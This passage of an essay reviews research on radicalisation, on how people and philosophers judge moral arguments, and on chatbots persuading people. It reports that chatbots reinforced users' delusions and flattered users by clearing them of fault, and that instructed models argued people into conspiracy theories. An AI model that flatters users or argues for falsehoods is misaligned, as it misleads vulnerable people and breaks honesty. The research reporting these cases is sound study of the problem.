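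McCauley and Moskalenko later separated opinions from actions by describing two pyramids. At the bottom of the opinion pyramid are people who don't care about a cause. Above them are sympathisers, then people who think violence is justified, and at the top those who feel personally obliged to use it. The action pyramid rises from people who do nothing, through activists who stay within the law and people who break it, to terrorists. People can skip levels in either pyramid, and someone can be high in one and low in the other. McCauley and Moskalenko estimate that 99% of people with radical opinions never act on them, while some people who act have no radical opinions beforehand.

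Other research also suggests that people often join before they believe. John Lofland and Rodney Stark, who watched an early group of Unification Church members in California, described conversion in 1965 as coming to accept the opinions of one's friends. In *Understanding Terror Networks* (2004), the psychiatrist Marc Sageman found that about two thirds of the jihadists he had information on were friends with other members before any of them joined. Ordinary political movements can work the same way. Ziad Munson interviewed American anti-abortion activists and found that many had been undecided, or had favoured legal abortion, when they first took part.

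Experiments offer some support. In a study published in 2024, researchers in 39 laboratories asked students to write an essay in favour of higher tuition fees, which most of them opposed. Afterwards, these students were more favourable to higher fees than students who had written about something neutral. Cognitive dissonance, the best-known theory of why this happens, predicts that the effect should depend on whether students felt free to refuse, but the study found that this made no difference.

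Most of this evidence comes from people's memories, and converts may misremember what they used to think. Some people do seem to have been persuaded before they felt any commitment to a group. In 2010 Roshonara Choudhry, a student in London, stabbed the member of parliament Stephen Timms because he had voted for the Iraq war. She belonged to no group, but she had watched more than a hundred hours of sermons by the jihadist preacher Anwar al-Awlaki. When commitment comes first, though, a group's arguments mainly have to satisfy people who already want to believe them. Such arguments can last for years even if they aren't hard to refute, and refuting them may change few minds.

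### How a long argument selects its believers

A group may also be confident because of who stayed to hear its whole case. The post *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* describes how this can happen even when nobody intends to deceive. Suppose a person's impression of an argument depends on its real strength plus a random error. People who find an argument unconvincing leave, so only those convinced by all the earlier arguments hear the later ones.

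Suppose 1,000 people start listening to an argument with ten steps, and one in five of those who hear each step rejects it and leaves:

| Step | People who hear it | People who leave |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 200 |
| 2 | 800 | 160 |
| 5 | 410 | 82 |
| 10 | 134 | 27 |

About 107 people, or 11%, accept all ten steps. They can truthfully say that 80% of those who heard the whole argument believe it. If all 1,000 had heard the whole argument and judged each step independently, only 11% would have accepted every step.

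The 893 critics look weak despite their number. Two of them chosen at random would have left at the same step only about one time in seven, and each rejected a step that four in five of the people who heard it accepted. A believer who talks to them one at a time hears a series of unpopular and apparently unrelated objections, and can easily conclude that none of the critics understood the argument.

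These numbers would be the same if the conclusion were true. Physicists who understand a difficult theory are also a small group who have followed a long argument, and most people who gave up partway through were wrong to doubt it. *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* adds that in fields where a few people are far more able than everyone else, outsiders find it especially hard to tell a small group that is right from one misled by selection. One of its examples of an uncommon belief that could spread this way is that AI safety research is the best use of charitable money.

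Real listeners also differ in how easily they are persuaded, so the share who leave at each step probably falls as the sceptical ones go. The Unification Church's workshops filtered people in this way, though by friendship as well as belief. But in Milgram's laboratory, nobody left during the first nineteen steps. A series of small steps can therefore keep most people or lose nearly all of them, and we can tell which has happened only by counting those who left.

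### Chatbots that reinforce delusions

Since 2025, doctors and journalists have described people who developed or deepened delusions during long conversations with chatbots. In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a recruiter near Toronto, asked ChatGPT to explain the number pi. Over three weeks and about 300 hours of conversation, he came to believe he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the internet, and he warned government agencies. Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman, who analysed the transcript for the New York Times that August, reported that he had asked the chatbot for a reality check more than fifty times and that it had reassured him.

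Brooks stopped believing his theory after he described it in a new conversation with another chatbot, Google's Gemini, which replied that the theory was almost certainly false. But when the journalists had Gemini and Anthropic's Claude continue from points inside the original conversation, both gave replies that supported the delusion, much as ChatGPT had. Although this was an informal test on one transcript, it is a clear example of a claim that seemed absurd at the start of the chain becoming acceptable partway through.

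*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models this process mathematically. In the model, a chatbot picks the reply that best supports what the user already thinks, and the user updates his beliefs by the rules of probability. Even this ideally rational user sometimes becomes confident in something false. The risk is smaller but remains if the chatbot can state only true facts, because it can still choose which ones to mention. The same is true if the user knows that the chatbot tends to flatter. The model shows that such spiraling is possible but does not estimate how often it happens.

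In March 2026, Jared Moore and colleagues at Stanford and elsewhere published the most detailed evidence from real conversations. They studied more than 390,000 messages from 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. About 15% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking, and the chatbots presented themselves as sentient in about 21% of theirs. Such claims were more common in longer conversations. But the study included only people who had already reported harm, so it cannot show how common that harm is. The delusions may also have caused the longer conversations, rather than the reverse.

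OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. That would be about 560,000 of the 800 million weekly users it then reported. But psychosis and mania were common long before chatbots, and the estimate does not separate people whom ChatGPT made worse from people who were already ill and happened to use it.

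## How well people and philosophers judge moral arguments

Asahara's followers heard his sermons inside a group that punished doubt. People who meet a moral argument without that pressure may judge it much better. The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber proposed in 2011 that humans evolved the ability to reason mainly to argue with one another. In their theory, speakers look for arguments for their own side and settle for weak ones, because they can improve an argument if a listener objects. Listeners have to be more careful, since a bad argument could mislead them. If this is right, misleading arguments are easy to make but also fairly easy to catch, which is the strongest case against the suspicion that refuting them takes more work than making them.

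### Lazy speakers and careful listeners

Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, tested the theory by presenting people's own arguments as someone else's. They asked 237 people in the United States to answer five logic problems and give a reason for each answer. Then they showed the problems again, each with an answer and a reason supposedly from another participant. For one problem, the answer and reason were the person's own, and the form showed a different answer as the one they had originally given. About half the participants later reported noticing the switch. Among the others, 56% rejected their own argument. They rejected 66% of their arguments for wrong answers but only 41% of those for right ones.

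A second experiment, with 174 people, gave similar figures of 58%, 69% and 43%. This time participants first gave a quick answer and then had to justify it. Justifying their answers did little to improve them. On the key problem, they changed 17% of wrong answers and 13% of right ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They told good arguments from bad ones only when they thought somebody else had written them.

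The gap in rejection rates between right and wrong answers is better evidence than the overall rejection rate, because people tend to keep whatever answer they believe they have already given. The gap is modest. If half of all arguments were good, someone who rejected them at the rates in the first experiment would judge about 62% correctly, compared with 50% by tossing a coin. Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* points out that the analysis left out everyone who noticed the trick, and that these people had done better on the problems. The rest may have paid little attention to the problems or their own answers.

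Mercier and his colleagues also tested whether people judge arguments fairly when they distrust the speaker. A mathematical proof, for example, should convince a competent audience even if they distrust the person presenting it. Mercier and Sperber (2019) report that people gave equally strong arguments similar ratings whether the source was trusted or distrusted. Both sets of experiments used arguments that listeners could check, so they don't show how well people judge arguments about right and wrong.

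### When the truth wins in a group

Groups can do far better than their members do alone on problems with a checkable answer. In a puzzle devised by the psychologist Peter Wason, four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show E, K, 4 and 7. The player must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on its back. Many people choose E and 4. The right answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule and nothing behind the 4 could. David Moshman and Molly Geil reported in 1998 that 9% of students working alone solved a version of this puzzle, and 75% of groups did. A member who sees the answer can explain it to the others in a sentence.

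In 1986 the psychologists Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis gave four conditions for a correct answer to win in this way:

- The members agree on a system for settling the question, such as arithmetic.
- They have enough information to settle it within that system.
- Those who are wrong know the system well enough to recognise a correct answer when they see one.
- Someone who is right has the ability, the motivation and the time to demonstrate the answer.

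A group usually solves a mathematical problem if one member has the correct answer. On vocabulary or analogy questions, that person generally needs the support of a second member. On matters of judgement, such as a mock jury's verdict, the majority usually decides.

If each of five people has a 30% chance of finding the right answer alone, the group will be right 83% of the time when one correct member is enough, 47% when it takes two, and 16% when the majority decides. Under majority rule, the group therefore does worse than any of its members would have done alone.

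Groups may also be better at rejecting bad answers than at recognising good ones. In *Collective Versus Individual Induction*, Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead (1991) asked people to work out a hidden rule. Groups of four did as well as the best of four individuals at rejecting implausible guesses, but only as well as the second best at recognising correct ones. That favours the critic over the misleading arguer. But Aramovich and Larson (2013) observe in *Strategic demonstration of problem solutions by groups* that few researchers have watched what group members do, so it isn't clear that demonstration explains the success of groups.

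Moral questions meet some of these conditions better than others. Wayland and Fuller agreed to settle the question of slavery by scripture, but it did not contain enough to settle the question for both of them. Philosophers have the ability and the time to demonstrate an answer, yet they have not reached agreement on the large questions of ethics. Frederick Douglass understood slavery better than almost any of his opponents, but as a slave he would not have been allowed to testify against a white man in a Southern court.

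The conditions are most nearly met when a speaker can show listeners that they are contradicting something they already believe. *Reasoning about Moral and Political Topics*, a chapter of Mercier and Sperber's *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), gives the campaign against the British slave trade as an example. Defenders of the trade relied on Edward Long's history of Jamaica and claimed that the colonies needed new captives because slaves there had too few children. William Wilberforce, who led the campaign in Parliament, quoted Long's own remark that slaves with the lightest work had the most children. He argued that owners would not need the trade if they treated their slaves less brutally. In 1792 three quarters of the House of Commons voted to abolish the trade gradually.

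The episode supports the view that ordinary listeners can recognise a good moral argument, but it also shows how much work it can take to make one. Thomas Clarkson had spent years travelling around England to collect testimony, while the slave trade's defenders could invent the claim that abolition would cost seventy million pounds. Parliament did not ban the trade until 1807.

Mercier and Sperber acknowledge that there is no agreed standard for testing whether discussion improves moral beliefs. They suggest testing children on questions that adults agree about. Patrick Leman and Gerard Duveen told nine-year-olds about John, who breaks six cups by accident when he opens a door, and David, who breaks one while trying to take sweets he isn't allowed. Most of the children thought John was naughtier. When two children who disagreed discussed it, they were five times more likely to settle on David,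 the adults' answer. But children hear that answer from parents and teachers, so the child who gave it may have won partly by sounding like a grown-up.

### Arguing for the opposite view

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, found that people will readily defend a moral opinion they have just rejected. They asked 160 people walking through a park to rate their agreement with twelve moral statements from 1 to 9. Half rated general principles and half rated current issues, such as whether it is wrong to hide illegal immigrants whom the Swedish government has decided to send home. When participants turned the page, a slip of paper on the form stuck to the back of the clipboard, revealing reversed versions of some statements next to the original ratings. Someone who had agreed that governments should be forbidden to monitor e-mail on a large scale now seemed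 to have agreed that they should be allowed to. The experimenters then asked each person to read out three answers, two of them reversed, and explain them.

Participants corrected about 47% of the reversed answers, usually assuming they had misread the question. But 69% of participants missed at least one reversal, and three raters who didn't know the participants' original views judged that 53% had clearly argued for the opposite view at least once. Participants noticed reversals of stronger opinions more often, but they still missed 31% of the reversals of answers at the very ends of the scale. People who said they held strong moral opinions in general were no better at noticing reversals than others.

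Some participants may have skimmed a sentence that differed from the original by only a word or two, or found it awkward to admit a mistake. Still, they readily gave reasons for the opposite view. This fits Mercier and Sperber's theory, because the participants were defending what they took to be their own view. It also suggests that bad moral conclusions don't reliably feel wrong. Hall and colleagues note that if moral opinions rested on strong gut feelings, the reversed statements should have felt wrong to participants.

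Hall and his colleagues later repeated the trick with Swedish voters before an election. The voters noticed only 22% of the altered answers, and many became open to voting for the other side. A larger test in Argentina, *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, found no change in how people intended to vote. Participants there were also less confident about altered answers than unaltered ones, even when they hadn't noticed the changes, so some may have detected a problem without being aware of it.

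### Philosophers and the order of cases

Philosophers spend years learning to judge arguments, and some evidence suggests that this training helps. In 1991 the psychologist Deanna Kuhn found that graduate students in philosophy evaluated arguments and evidence much better than other groups, including schoolteachers. But an argument in ethics usually needs a premise that rests on a judgment about an example, and philosophers' judgments about examples depend on things that should not matter.

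Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, showed pairs of moral dilemmas to more than 300 philosophers and to two comparison groups. In one dilemma, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people, and someone can throw a switch to send it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one. In another, the only way to save the five is to push a man in front of the boxcar. People generally judge pushing more harshly, but those who saw the pushing case first were more likely to judge the two actions alike than those who saw the switch case first. The order affected philosophers as much as it affected the comparison groups.

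The order of the cases also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. The doctrine of double effect holds that using a person's death as a means is worse than causing it as a side effect, which explains why pushing might be worse than throwing the switch. Philosophers who saw the pushing case first were less likely to endorse the doctrine. They seem to have chosen a principle to fit verdicts that the order of the cases had helped to produce.

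The effect on principles was less consistent than the effect on verdicts. Philosophers showed it for double effect and for moral luck (whether a drunk driver who kills someone is more to blame than one who gets home safely), but not for the principle that doing harm is worse than allowing it. Non-philosophers showed exactly the opposite pattern, which the researchers had not predicted.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman tried to remove the bias in a second study, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015). They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects, from departments they had not contacted before. Half of the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, and had to wait at least fifteen seconds before answering. The study added a choice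 between two responses to a disease that will otherwise kill 800 people. One saves 200 for certain, and the other has a one in four chance of saving everyone. People usually prefer the certain option when the description gives the number who will be saved, and the gamble when it gives the number who will die, although the numbers are the same.

Both the order and the wording swayed philosophers at least as much as the comparison group. Philosophers who already knew these puzzles, had stable opinions about them, or claimed expertise on them were no less affected. The delay made no difference, but it lasted only fifteen seconds, while someone writing an article would think for months and hear objections from colleagues. In 2022 Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann compared expert ethicists with laypeople on five known biases. Some of the biases affected the ethicists too, but they did slightly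 better than laypeople in some cases.

These studies tested judgments about examples, not whether philosophers can find a faulty step in an argument. But an author who wants a doubtful premise to seem obvious can choose which example comes first without extra effort, and a critic with a philosophy degree may then find the premise obvious too.

### Whether skill makes rationalising easier

Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016), in *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*, argue that skill in philosophy may even make matters worse. By their definition, people rationalise when something irrelevant to a conclusion's truth, such as self-interest, leads them to favour it and also distorts their search for reasons to support it. In their example, a newspaper seller hands a customer $20 in change by mistake. The customer, who would have condemned anyone else for keeping the money, tells herself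 that the seller is incompetent, that last week's papers were wet, and that everybody keeps extra change.

Philosophical training gives people more material for rationalising. An ethicist who wants to steal a library book, for example, can find a passable excuse in half a dozen moral theories. Ellis and Schwitzgebel (2018) compare rationalising to a crime, which needs a motive and an opportunity. In ethics, people have a motive because they care about the answers, and an opportunity because so much depends on what seems plausible. Small biases at many steps can lead to a conclusion that an unbiased person would never have reached.

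They offer Immanuel Kant as a possible case. Kant argued that women and servants should not vote, and that a child born outside marriage is outside the protection of the law, so the law may overlook its killing. It is hard to believe he reached these conclusions by argument alone. Mercier and Sperber make a similar point about Thomas Jefferson, who wrote that all men are created equal but owned nearly two hundred slaves. They think he needed his great skill at reasoning to reconcile this belief with owning slaves. George Washington, who freed his slaves in his will, apparently could not reconcile the two.

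Historical examples are weak evidence, because many people with no philosophical training held the same opinions as Kant and Jefferson. Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust published a better test in 2014. If ethicists are especially good at inventing excuses, their stated moral opinions should match their own behaviour more closely than other people's do. The study found no closer match among ethicists, and the correlation was low to moderate for ethicists, other philosophers and professors in other fields. This result counts against the idea that training increases rationalising, but it is not evidence that training reduces it.

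Schwitzgebel and Ellis suggest two signs of rationalising that experimenters could look for more directly. A person who is rationalising would stay just as confident if the stated reason were removed, and would not have found that reason good enough without a motive to accept it. An experimenter could randomly give some philosophers and some laypeople a stake in a moral conclusion, ask for their reasons, and then refute those reasons. If skill helps people rationalise, the philosophers with a stake should find more reasons than the laypeople with a stake, and lose less confidence when the reasons are refuted.

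Schwitzgebel and Ellis admit that argument sometimes defeats self-interest. Peter Singer, an Australian philosopher, has persuaded some people that they should give most of their wealth to charity, and presumably few of them wanted to believe it. A common reply to worries about rationalising is that other philosophers will refute a bad argument, whatever the author's motives. Schwitzgebel and Ellis doubt this, because the critics may share the author's bias. Most educated readers in Kant's time, for example, were men with servants.

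### Arguments that change few minds

Many moral arguments have little effect. Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues (2018), in *Reasons probably won't change your mind*, gave people moral dilemmas with two options. After choosing, participants read reasons for the option they had chosen, for the other option, or for both. Those who read only opposing reasons changed their minds slightly more often than those who read only supporting ones, but most people in every group kept their first choice. Participants also rated the reasons for their own side as better.

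Each option in dilemmas of this kind has something in its favour, and participants may already have thought of the opposing reasons, so keeping their choice may be reasonable. A longer exchange that answers a person's own objections, such as a conversation with a chatbot, might change more minds. Rehren (2020) measured how stable moral judgements are over time and found that when they changed, there was seldom evidence that reasons had caused the change. Along with the reversed surveys, this suggests that many people resist an opponent's argument but gradually change their opinions without one.

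The best-known example of resistance to argument comes from the American psychologist Jonathan Haidt. He told people about a brother and sister who have sex once, use two kinds of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people said it was wrong and gave about nine reasons each, such as the risk of birth defects. The experimenter answered every reason using details from the story, but most people still said it was wrong. Haidt concluded that their reasons had never been the source of their judgement. Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019), in *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*, defend the participants by arguing that a person may think the act wrong because it could easily have done harm, just as driving home drunk is wrong even if nobody gets hurt. On this reading, the participants had noticed a real gap in the experimenter's case but could not identify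 it when questioned.

Mercier and Sperber also think it can be rational to resist an argument one cannot answer. A person who trusts climate scientists may be unable to rebut a sceptic on the spot, but can reasonably expect that the scientists could. How much an argument that a listener cannot answer should persuade them depends on how often false claims have such arguments too. Suppose a skilled speaker can find an argument that a listener cannot answer for 80% of true moral claims and for 60% of false ones. If the listener thought a claim had a 5% chance of being true, hearing such an argument for it should raise that to only about 6.6%.

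This caution protects listeners from most misleading arguments, but it also makes them slow to accept true claims. A Pennsylvania Quaker who owned slaves in 1688 and thought this was very unlikely to be a sin could have read the Germantown protest, found no answer to it, and, reasonably given his prior beliefs, barely changed his mind.

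## Chatbots arguing with people about facts and morals

A chatbot can answer each objection within seconds, so it might change minds that a written argument would not. A Quaker who thought of an objection to the Germantown protest, for example, could put the page down and keep his opinion. Chatbots are also useful for testing Aristotle's view that truth should prevail when speakers are equally skilled. They allow a cleaner test than human speakers do, because researchers can have the same language model argue for a true claim with some people and a false one with others.

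### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues asked almost 4,000 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Each person then discussed it with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to argue for or against it. Participants rated their belief in the theory from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so a chatbot arguing against a theory was nearly always defending the truth.

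The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without its safeguards. Belief rose by 13.6 points on average when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The ordinary version of GPT-4o had much the same effects, since it argued for the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was instructed to. Truth did have an advantage among the largest changes in belief. In the first experiment, 16% of those who heard the case against a theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for one.

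The researchers then told the misled participants what had happened, and a second conversation with the model corrected the false claims from the first. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. One participant in the second experiment, who suspected that the government controls people's behaviour with chemical trails from aircraft, went from 49% sure to 99%, then to 10% after the correction.

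This counts against the suspicion that misleading arguments are harder to refute than to make, because undoing the harm took about as much work as doing it. But the correction had advantages that most critics lack. It came immediately, it addressed the particular false claims each person had heard, and the researchers had just told participants that the chatbot had misled them.

When the researchers told ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate information, its arguments for conspiracy theories raised belief by about 4.6 points instead of 11.9, while its arguments against them worked about as well as before. Part of the drop came from conversations in which the chatbot began presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. But it could still mislead people by choosing suggestive true statements and leaving out the context. Even in the first experiment, the quarter of conversations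 with the most accurate claims raised belief by 10.7 points. George Fitzhugh had used accurate reports of child labour in the same way to defend slavery. A critic who checks such an argument claim by claim may find nothing false in it.

The last experiment used newer models. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 all raised belief in conspiracies by 16 to 23 points when instructed to. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the conspiracy theory whatever its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points. So whether truth had an advantage depended partly on how the developer had built the model.

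Participants in that experiment also drafted social media posts about their theory and rated how likely they would be to share them. The proportion willing to post in favour of the theory fell by about 24 percentage points after participants heard the case against it, and rose by at most 9 points, depending on the model, after they heard the case for it. People seem more careful about what they repeat in public than about what they believe, which would slow the spread of a misleading argument even if it convinced them.

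### Finding out whether the adviser was right

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on questions with known answers. One question asked on which day a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day was half as big as on day ten. Participants answered 30 such questions, then discussed five of them with an assistant that argued for an answer the researchers had assigned. In most conversations the assistant was a language model.

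The third experiment gives the hardest test of whether people learn to distrust a bad adviser. For some participants, the assistant argued for the right answer on the first four questions, and for others it argued for the wrong answer every time. Some learned the correct answer after each conversation and others did not. The fifth question was the one that each person had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, and this time every assistant argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how many people it persuaded:

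| Assistant's record on the first four questions | Participants learned the correct answers | Participants did not |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, people were no more wary of an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row than of one that had been right. The gap between 48% and 38% could be due to chance. With feedback, they learned to distrust the assistant that had been wrong, but one with a good record still talked two thirds of them out of a correct answer they had been almost certain of.

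Participants who got feedback in these experiments learned the correct answer after every conversation. Jones and colleagues point out that people seldom get feedback so promptly in ordinary life, and may never get it on interpersonal or political matters. Someone who asks a chatbot for moral advice is like the participants who never learned the answers. If he follows its advice and tells a friend a hard truth, he will find out whether the friend stops speaking to him, but not whether he should have said it. He may also trust the chatbot about right and wrong because it has been reliable about tax or medicine. The experiments didn't test whether trust carries over from one subject to another, but they show that a record of good answers can make people accept a bad one.

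### When truth has an advantage

To measure the truth advantage, Jones and colleagues pooled conversations in which a language model disagreed with the participant and its track record did not indicate whether it was right this time. The models persuaded people 81% of the time when they argued for the correct answer and 71% when they argued for a wrong one. People who had been unsure accepted false answers about as readily as true ones, with an estimated gap of about 1 percentage point for someone who had been 50% confident. The estimated gap was about 17 points for someone who had been 90% confident, mostly because confident people who were right were hard to persuade.

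Confidence may protect true beliefs less well in ethics. People who were confidently wrong about these puzzles were still fairly easy to correct, presumably because the assistant could show them the physics or the arithmetic. No such demonstration existed to correct a confident slaveholder, so his confidence protected his false opinion as well as it could have protected a true one.

The last experiment compared GPT-5 with human persuaders. People succeeded 65% of the time when they argued for the correct answer and 33% of the time when they argued for a wrong one. GPT-5 succeeded 78% and 63% of the time. Truth's advantage was therefore smaller with GPT-5 than with people, though the difference was not statistically significant. Aristotle would have expected the stronger advocate to increase that advantage. Human persuaders did worst when they defended a wrong answer they had themselves rejected,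 succeeding only 26% of the time. Some of truth's usual advantage may therefore arise because people argue badly for what they don't believe.

Some false answers were also hard for a language model to defend. GPT-4.5, which the researchers used in the first three experiments, gave up in 54% of conversations when it had to argue that the sourdough starter reached half its final size on day five. Anyone can check that the correct answer is day nine, since the starter doubles overnight. Across all four experiments, language models gave up in only 8% of the conversations in which they had to defend a wrong answer. GPT-5 never gave up, but the researchers had dropped the sourdough question before they used it.

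### Moral opinions after a short conversation

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people in Hong Kong rated how immoral eight acts were on a scale from 1 to 9. The acts were fairly mild, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly, or a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. After rating each act, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again. For half of the acts, the chatbot only talked about neutral subjects, such as cats and dogs. For the other half, it argued for a more lenient view if the person had rated the act above 5 and a stricter one if they had rated it below 5.

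The average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 when the chatbot argued for leniency and rose from 3.2 to 4.4 when it argued for strictness. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated the acts again, and the averages had moved slightly further, to 6.8 and 4.7. This further movement was not statistically significant, so the results suggest only that the changes lasted.

Some of the change might have happened without any argument. Ratings that start unusually high or low tend to be closer to the middle the next time, and the chatbot always argued toward the middle. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this out. The neutral conversations alone can't rule it out, because ratings in that condition averaged about 5.5, so any drift toward the middle from above and below would have largely cancelled out.

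*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that such changes last. The study used one chatbot set up to reason from moral rules and another set up to reason from the best overall outcome. In the first of two experiments, 124 people judged twenty dilemmas, discussed them a week later with one of the chatbots, and judged them again two weeks after that. Each chatbot moved people toward the theory it used, and the shifts were still present at the end, although the shift toward rules had weakened. The second experiment found that such shifts also affected people's opinions of public policies.

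Both chatbots used GPT-4o. Because the same model persuaded people of two rival theories, its success is not evidence for either. A philosopher who thinks one of the theories is false would say that the experiment misled half of the participants, but philosophers disagree about which half.

Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, gave 130 people in Japan trolley versions of the switch and pushing dilemmas from the experiments on philosophers. ChatGPT then argued against each person's answers. About 32% reversed their judgement about the switch and 37% their judgement about pushing the man. The researchers had expected the judgement about pushing to be harder to change, because it rests more on emotion.

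A third is a large share compared with the earlier experiments, in which people only read opposing reasons and mostly kept their first choice. But Tamura and colleagues gave everyone a counterargument, so nobody knows how many would have changed their answer if asked twice without one. Participants answered on a six-point scale with no midpoint, so someone who moved from 3 to 4 counted as reversing. People who were less confident at first were more likely to reverse, as with the factual questions.

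None of these studies measures whether the new opinions were worse than the old ones. Someone who becomes more lenient toward the teacher with the ruler may have been misled, or may have thought of something that excuses her. If a trolley dilemma has a right answer and people reversed in both directions on it, some of them moved away from that answer, but the researchers couldn't tell which ones. The results show that a chatbot can change moral opinions, but not that it does so more easily with a misleading argument than with a good one.

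### Recommendations without reasons

A chatbot's argument may not be what persuades people. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, tested this on 663 people in Britain with everyday choices between selfishness and generosity. In one, a man has agreed to sell an old laptop to his uncle for $200, then finds he could get $300 online. A chatbot recommended the selfish choice to everyone. It gave some participants sensible reasons and others only a neutral restatement of the situation. The rest read absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold too cheaply.

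Adding sensible reasons made the recommendation no more persuasive. Absurd reasons moved people toward the generous choice, by about as much as the recommendation alone moved them toward the selfish one. The researchers had not predicted this effect of absurd reasons and advise caution about it. Krügel and colleagues similarly reported in 2026 that adding a short justification to a chatbot's recommendation made no difference in a dilemma about sacrificing a life.

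Landes and colleagues conclude that people accept a recommendation if nothing in it looks obviously wrong. Participants did notice the quality of the reasons, and rated the chatbot as most trustworthy when its reasons were sensible. In an earlier experiment, people lost trust in a chatbot after it gave a series of inappropriate, rambling answers, but they followed its next piece of advice about as much as other participants did. Like the participants in the conspiracy experiments, they could be persuaded by a source they had little reason to rely on.

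These findings count partly against the suspicion that misleading moral arguments are easier to produce than to refute. If a bare recommendation works as well as a reasoned one, nobody needs a clever argument to promote a bad conclusion, and listeners are less persuaded by a ridiculous argument. But a misleading argument that sounds sensible would pass the quick check that catches a ridiculous one. Refuting it might also change few minds, because people who accepted the conclusion on the chatbot's word have no reason to give it up when the argument fails.

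The sensible reasons may also have had little effect because they contained little that was new. Anyone can see that $300 is more than $200. An argument about something people had overlooked might have had more effect.

### Taking the side of whoever asks

In most everyday conversations, nobody instructs the chatbot to persuade, but it may still defend what the user has already done. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that leading models told users they were not at fault in 51% of cases where an online community had voted that they were at fault.

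Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, asked four models about the same conflicts from both sides. In one example, a fifteen-year-old is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner. In the reversed version, the mother asks whether she was wrong to go out. The model answered that neither was at fault. DeepSeek's model did this in 82.3% of about 1,000 conflicts through the interface for programmers, but in 43% through the public app. On most measures, however, the public apps flattered users more.

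A model can sometimes clear both people without contradicting itself. Some quarrels are nobody's fault, and the models could only answer "at fault" or "not at fault" about the person asking. The two versions also stress different facts. The mother, for example, calls her evening a much-needed night out. Still, the online community had sided with one party in each of these conflicts, and a model that clears almost everyone who asks gives them little useful information.

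The models can also judge the same act differently depending on whether they are speaking to the person who did it. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) found that seven models' replies to users were more agreeable or less committal than their independent assessments. Flattery may also make people easier to persuade. In the conversations Jones and colleagues analysed, praise in the assistant's first message was the only opening tactic that predicted success, though the researchers had not assigned it at random.

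A chatbot can therefore give each person in a quarrel an argument for their own innocence. Either person could expose the problem in a minute by asking again from the other's side, but someone who likes the first answer has little reason to do that.

### Speed and the cost of replying

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with skilled human persuaders in text conversations about British policy. The persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They raised people's agreement with a policy by 8.3 points out of 100, and the models raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, a model was more than three times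 as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children.

The models' advantage came largely from how much they wrote. The debaters took 95 seconds to write a message of about 54 words, while the models produced 294 words almost at once. At their own pace, the debaters would need nearly nine minutes to write that much. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it and studied its replies.

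This makes Bastiat's complaint about his protectionist opponents more serious. He needed a long dissertation to answer a few words, and a person arguing with a language model has to answer hundreds of words at a time. But a critic can use a language model too, as Costello and colleagues did to correct conspiracy theories. Speed then helps both sides, and the side with the better system has the advantage, whether or not it is right. Hackenburg and colleagues did not compare true claims with false ones, so their results don't show which would gain more.

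The experiments on moral opinions also don't measure how hard it is to refute the chatbot's arguments, because nobody tried to answer them. To find out, researchers could give a critic the transcript of a conversation that changed someone's mind, record how long the critic takes to write a reply, and see how much of the change the reply undoes. They would still have to decide which of the chatbot's arguments deserved refuting.

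## Training AI systems to argue about ethics

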